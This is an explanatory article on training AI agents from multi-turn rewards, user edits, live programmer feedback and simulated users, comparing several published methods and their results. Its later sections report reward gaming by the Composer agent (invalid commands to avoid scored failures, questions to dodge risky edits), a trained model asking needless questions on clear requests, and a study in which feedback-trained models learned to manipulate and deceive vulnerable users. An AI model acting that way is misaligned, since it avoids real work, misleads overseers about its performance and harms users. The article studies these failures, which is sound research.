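The RLHF method used to train chatbots scores each reply separately. This suits questions with short answers, but many tasks take a whole conversation, and the reply that looks best now may not lead to the best result. For example, someone may ask for help with an article about optimism without saying who will read it. A finished draft looks more helpful than a question about the readers, so a model trained on single replies learns to write the draft. The person then needs several messages to correct it.

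Researchers have trained agents using rewards that cover the whole conversation, and using people's responses to an agent's work, such as editing it, complaining about it or keeping it. In many of these experiments, a second language model simulates the user, so the results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real user.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by simulating how the conversation might continue. The model being trained first proposes several replies to the same message. For each reply, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays a user with a goal that the first model can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. A program then scores each simulated conversation:

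$$R^* = S - \min(\lambda n,\ 1) + J$$

$S$ measures how well the final product meets the user's goal, for example whether the code works. $n$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. $J$ is another language model's rating, between 0 and 1, of how interactive the conversation was. The reply's reward is the average of $R^*$ over its simulated continuations.

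In one example, the simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The trained model first asks about such choices. A judge that rates single replies for helpfulness scores the code higher. Both replies score zero on a test of correctness, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. The question scores clearly higher only when the replies are evaluated by simulating the rest of the conversation, where it leads to a program that passes every test.

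For example, if a quarter of the conversations that begin with code end in a working program, with an average length penalty of 0.3 and an average rating of 0.4, the formula gives writing code a reward of 0.25 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.35. If three quarters of the conversations that begin with a question succeed, with a penalty of 0.2 and a rating of 0.7, the reward for asking is 1.25. Training with DPO or ordinary reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to ask. Simulating two further turns gave the best balance between results and computation.

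The table compares Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with a version of it trained with online DPO, in which the model keeps generating new replies as it learns. The middle column shows the original model with an instruction to ask questions.

| Task | Untrained | Told to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document editing (similarity to a target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding (average pass rate) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
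| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues summarise these results as an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the middle column. The absolute gains are two to four points. They also report a 46% improvement in interactivity, but training rewarded interactivity directly, so that result is weaker evidence of whether the model helps people.

They then tested the model with 201 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. Participants were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time with the trained model than with the untrained one. Of those who used the trained model, 57% rated their document "very good", compared with 39% of those who used the untrained one. One participant complained that the untrained model agreed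 with nearly everything, and another that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

The participants rated their own documents, so the study doesn't show whether other readers would have preferred them. They also had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant. This rule favored a model that asks questions, because participants couldn't stop early even if the first draft was good.

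Training a model to ask for clarification can also lead it to ask unnecessary questions when a request is clear. Wu and colleagues tested the model they had trained on coding on unrelated questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, compared with 90% for the untrained model.

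### Giving credit to single turns

A conversation can succeed despite a useless question or fail despite a good one. In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) try to identify which turns affected the outcome. They use a judge that can see the correct answer, which is available during training but not when the agent is in use.

Their main task is to write a Python function from a vague description. The agent can exchange up to ten rounds of messages with a simulated collaborator, who sees the reference code and answers questions about it in plain language. At the end, the agent earns 1 if its function passes all ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers collected 15,000 such conversations in advance and paired better ones with worse ones on the same task. The judge learns to score every turn by reducing the error

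$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t A(o_t^+,a_t^+,c) - \beta\sum_t A(o_t^-,a_t^-,c)\Big)$$

$A$ is the estimated advantage of a turn, where $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ the agent's message and $c$ the reference code. The plus signs mark the better conversation and the minus signs the worse one. This is the Bradley-Terry error used to train reward models, except that a conversation's score is the sum of its turns' scores.

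Suppose $\beta$ is 1, the turns of the better conversation score 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and those of the worse one score 0.1, −0.3 and 0.1. The totals are 0.9 and −0.1, so the judge assigns a 73% probability to the correct ranking. A single pair isn't enough to tell which turn mattered, because training raises the score of every turn in the better conversation. But over thousands of pairs, useful questions appear more often in the better conversations, so they end up with higher scores.

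The agent then trains without further conversations. At each turn of a stored conversation, it generates 16 possible messages, and the judge ranks them. DPO makes the top half more likely and the bottom half less likely. CollabLLM, by contrast, has to simulate new continuations for the replies it compares.

Llama-3.1-8B solved 6.9% of the programming tasks when it had to answer at once and 22.4% when it could talk to the collaborator first. Training it with DPO on whole conversations raised its success rate to 34.4%, and training it with SWEET-RL raised it to 40.4%, the same as the much larger GPT-4o. When the judge in SWEET-RL could not see the reference code, the success rate fell to 31.2%, below that of DPO on whole conversations.

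This may explain an apparently conflicting result in *UserRL* (2025), a set of eight training environments with simulated users. Scoring the whole conversation worked better there than scoring each turn separately. Scoring turns separately seems to help only if the judge has enough information to tell good turns from bad ones. A reference solution provides that information for code, but there is no reference solution for planning someone's holiday.

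### Learning from edits and complaints

People who use a writing assistant often correct its text before they send it. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) treat these corrections as feedback that requires no extra work from the user. They measure the user's effort as the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, and the agent's objective is to keep the total low over many documents.

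CIPHER learns a user's preferences from their edits without changing the language model. If someone rewrites a summary as bullet points, the model receives both versions and describes a preference that would explain the edit, such as "short bullet points". CIPHER stores this description with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions and adds the result to the model's instructions. If the user then changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Because the preferences are in words, the user can read and correct them. Changing the instructions also takes much less computation than training a separate model for every user, and avoids the risk that further training will undo a model's safety training.

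Across 200 emails, the simulated user's edits averaged 156 tokens when the agent did no learning, 42 with the best version of CIPHER, and 9 when the agent knew the user's true preferences. For summaries, the averages were 241, 165, and 33. Learning one general preference for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, because the user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia articles but a children's story for news reports.

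GPT-4 simulated the user in these experiments, following preferences that the researchers had written. Seven people compared CIPHER's summaries with those of the best rival method and preferred CIPHER's in 73% of pairs. Three others edited summaries by hand, but they followed the researchers' preferences, and no part of the test used anyone's own preferences.

Chatbot users are more likely to send another message than to edit the reply. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined over a million recorded conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o sort the users' messages. About 27% repeated an earlier request with some feedback, such as asking for more detail, and only 1% were praise.

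The researchers turned these complaints into training data. A model revises its earlier reply based on the user's next message, and the revision is paired with the original for DPO as the better reply. The model also receives a short profile of the user's tastes, drawn from their earlier conversations. For requests without a complaint, a second method generates 64 replies, and a reward model given the profile picks the best and the worst.

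Many user complaints are poor training material. Some ask for something harmful, and others contradict the original request. Jin and colleagues therefore apply several quality checks, and they discard a revision if a reward model trained on other people's preferences scores it below the original. On their test with real requests, training on unfiltered revisions improved the results by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points with filtering.

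Much of the improvement also didn't depend on the users' feedback. An OpenAI model compared each trained model's replies with ChatGPT's original ones. The starting model won 32.5% of these comparisons. A version trained on replies rewritten from scratch, without the user's feedback, won 46.3%, and the version that used the feedback won 52.0%. The feedback therefore accounts for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained.

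Another weakness of the training data was that users had complained about replies that were not in the training pairs, because the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. In a separate check, ten people each compared 50 replies and preferred the trained models to the original Llama model nearly three quarters of the time, although they were judging other people's conversations. For mathematics, where no suitable recordings existed, simulated users pointed out which step was wrong without correcting it, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

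### Learning from what programmers keep

Coding tools can learn from live users on a much larger scale. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

A bad suggestion is distracting, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Jackson and colleagues explain their reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is

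$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance earns −0.15, so the model should not show it. The model only has to learn which choice earns more, without ever stating the probability.

One model that suggests code to programmers is trained with a learning rule that requires data from the model's current version. After every update, its developers have to release the new version to users and collect their responses, which takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. The number of accepted suggestions per request therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got about as much useful help as before with fewer interruptions.

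GitHub first tried to train a similar feature for its Copilot assistant without records of live editing. It used pull requests, which are completed code changes that programmers submit for review. The resulting model tended to leave unfinished code unchanged, often did nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. A pull request shows the finished change but not the half-written lines that came before it, so the model had the same problem of distribution shift as a car trained by behavioral cloning.

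Cursor has since applied live training to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they use live users mainly because a computer is easier to simulate than the person directing it. Cursor can release a new version every five hours if it passes a set of tests. In a comparison on live users, programmers kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

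Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. The training system discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, the agent began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the researchers changed the reward.

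CollabLLM's training encourages questions, but its reward depends on whether the conversation eventually produces a good result, so a pointless question lengthens the conversation without improving the result. Composer's training made a question safer than an edit however the task turned out, so the model learned to ask questions to avoid work. The Minecraft assistant that learned to stop placing blocks had the same incentive to avoid acting.

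### Deciding when to involve the person

An agent can also hand over part of the task. The problem resembles that of a robot deciding when to call its supervisor, except that the agent may be searching an encyclopedia or a shopping site. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model-based Human-Agent Collaboration for Complex Task Solving*, train a separate model to decide, at each step, whether the agent or a person should act. Their method, ReHAC, uses the reward

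$$R = T - \lambda C$$

where $T$ is the quality of the final answer, $C$ is the number of steps the person takes, and $\lambda$ is the price of each step. Suppose the agent's answer would score 0.40 without help, 0.70 if a person took one step, and 0.75 if they took two. At a price of 0.08, the rewards are 0.40, 0.62 and 0.59, so one step is best. If the price falls to 0.02, two steps are best.

ReHAC was tested with people on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several encyclopedia articles. For one question, the agent had to say which came first, the Seven Days Battles or the Battle of Manila. It found several battles of Manila and answered "unknown". ReHAC gave that step to a person, who saw that all of them took place after the Seven Days Battles and answered correctly.

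ReHAC earned a higher reward than an agent that was only told to decide for itself when to ask for help. It used about 30% more human steps than that agent when the penalty for human help was 0.06, and about 20% fewer when it was 0.1. Because human help was expensive to collect, GPT-4 stood in for the person in the tests on two other datasets. In one of these simulated tests, on HotpotQA with a penalty of 0.08, GPT-4 took about half of the steps, or roughly two per question. An agent that needs this much help saves little work, though the agent here was a ChatGPT model from 2023. The method also assumes that the person is better at the task than the agent, which Feng and colleagues expect to become less true.

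A person may want to step in for reasons unrelated to ability. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks on real websites with an agent. Half the tasks were standard, such as finding a flight within a budget, and the participants chose the rest. They could pause the agent and take over at any time.

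People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get past menus the agent couldn't operate, and to express preferences they hadn't thought to mention. Some realised they cared about the brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. People took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps in standard tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in their own tasks. The paper gives a total of 1,476 human steps, but these averages imply only about 500, so it is unclear how many examples of human control the data contain.

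Guo and colleagues divided the participants into four groups: those who rarely stepped in, those who often did, those who stepped in briefly and returned control, and those who took over late and finished the task themselves. The number of groups was a setting of the algorithm, and 20 people are too few to show that users in general fall into these groups.

The researchers then trained models to predict at each step whether the person would step in. People did so at only about one step in eight, so a model that never predicted it would be right 87.5% of the time. To measure timing, they also used a score for each takeover:

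$$\text{score} = \frac{\sigma\big(I - 0.2\sum_i d_i^2\big)}{\sigma(1)}$$

$I$ is 1 if the model predicts the takeover at exactly the right step and 0 if it doesn't. Each $d_i$ is the number of steps by which a false alarm came too early. A correct prediction scores 1 with no false alarms and 0.42 with one false alarm three steps early. A model that never predicts a takeover scores 0.68, so the formula ranks it above a model that finds the right step after that early alarm, though users may not prefer it.

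Trained models predicted takeovers 61% to 63% better than untrained models. Users rated a working web agent 36.8% more useful when it included the predictor. These ratings are more direct evidence for the approach than the prediction scores, because the people who gave them experienced the interruptions themselves.

### How closely do simulated users match real ones?

The table shows where people took part. The entries for training describe whose responses the agent, or the model that guided it, learned from.

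| Work | Source of feedback in training | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, CollabLLM | Simulated users | 201 people wrote documents with it |
| Zhou and colleagues, SWEET-RL | Stored conversations with simulated collaborators | None |
| Gao and colleagues, CIPHER | Edits by a simulated user | 7 people compared summaries, 3 edited them |
| Jin and colleagues | Recorded messages from real users; simulated users for mathematics | 10 people compared replies |
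| Jackson and colleagues, Tab | Live users | Live users |
| Jackson and colleagues, Composer | Live users | Live users |
| Feng and colleagues, ReHAC | Stored steps by people or GPT-4 | People on one dataset, GPT-4 on the others |
| Guo and colleagues | Recorded takeovers by 20 people | A study with a working web agent |

Simulated users can be good enough for some purposes. *UserRL* reports that, in some tests, agents trained with simulated users also did well with real ones. At two of the three penalties for using human help, ReHAC earned more reward with real people when it had learned from GPT-4's steps instead of human ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was more consistent than a group of different people, so its pattern was easier to learn.

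Direct comparisons with people are less favourable to simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who took the simulated user's place in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines how users behave and how they judge the agent, real people scored 92.7 and the best simulated user scored 76.0.

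In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran the retail tasks from the same benchmark with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. That is more than SWEET-RL's 6-point lead over training on whole conversations, although the tasks are different. Tests with simulated users understated agents' success on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent tuned to simulated users may serve these speakers worse without the tests showing it.

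SWEET-RL's simulated collaborator can look up every answer in the reference code, while a real client may have only a rough idea of what they want. An agent trained with this collaborator could learn to ask detailed questions that a real client can't answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the difference but chose a fixed reference because it makes the simulated answers and the scoring more reliable.

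### Learning to please or mislead

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether an agent trained on approval will manipulate people to get it. They trained language models with reinforcement learning on simulated feedback such as a thumbs-up, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users.

Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Training for user approval favours this behaviour. Suppose 60% of users approve of an honest reply, while 95% of vulnerable users and 20% of others approve of a manipulative one. Manipulating everyone would lower overall approval to 21.5%, but manipulating only the vulnerable 2% would raise it from 60% to 60.7%. The change is so small that neither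 the average rating nor a check of a few dozen conversations would be likely to reveal it.

As remedies, Williams and Carroll tried continued safety training and a language-model judge that filtered out problematic replies during training. Each helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models sometimes learned subtler manipulation. Problematic replies that the judge misses can still earn a reward, as with the Blocker in Road Runner.

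These users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how many real people are vulnerable. But a milder version of the problem occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The usual tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. It first changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the earlier version, and said it would treat such problems as a reason to block future releases.

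Jackson and colleagues are more optimistic about live feedback in their paper on Composer. They argue that an agent that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but programmers who need working code will notice when the code fails, and their complaints help the developers repair the reward. This worked for the broken commands and the evasive questions. But it depends on users finding out that the agent's output was bad. Code that a programmer keeps has usually worked in some use, while someone who approves of comforting medical advice may never learn that it was wrong.

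Personalisation could make flattery harder to filter out. In Jin and colleagues' method, the reward model that checks revisions also takes the user's profile as input. If the profile records that the user dislikes being contradicted, an agreeable but mistaken reply may score higher and pass the filter.
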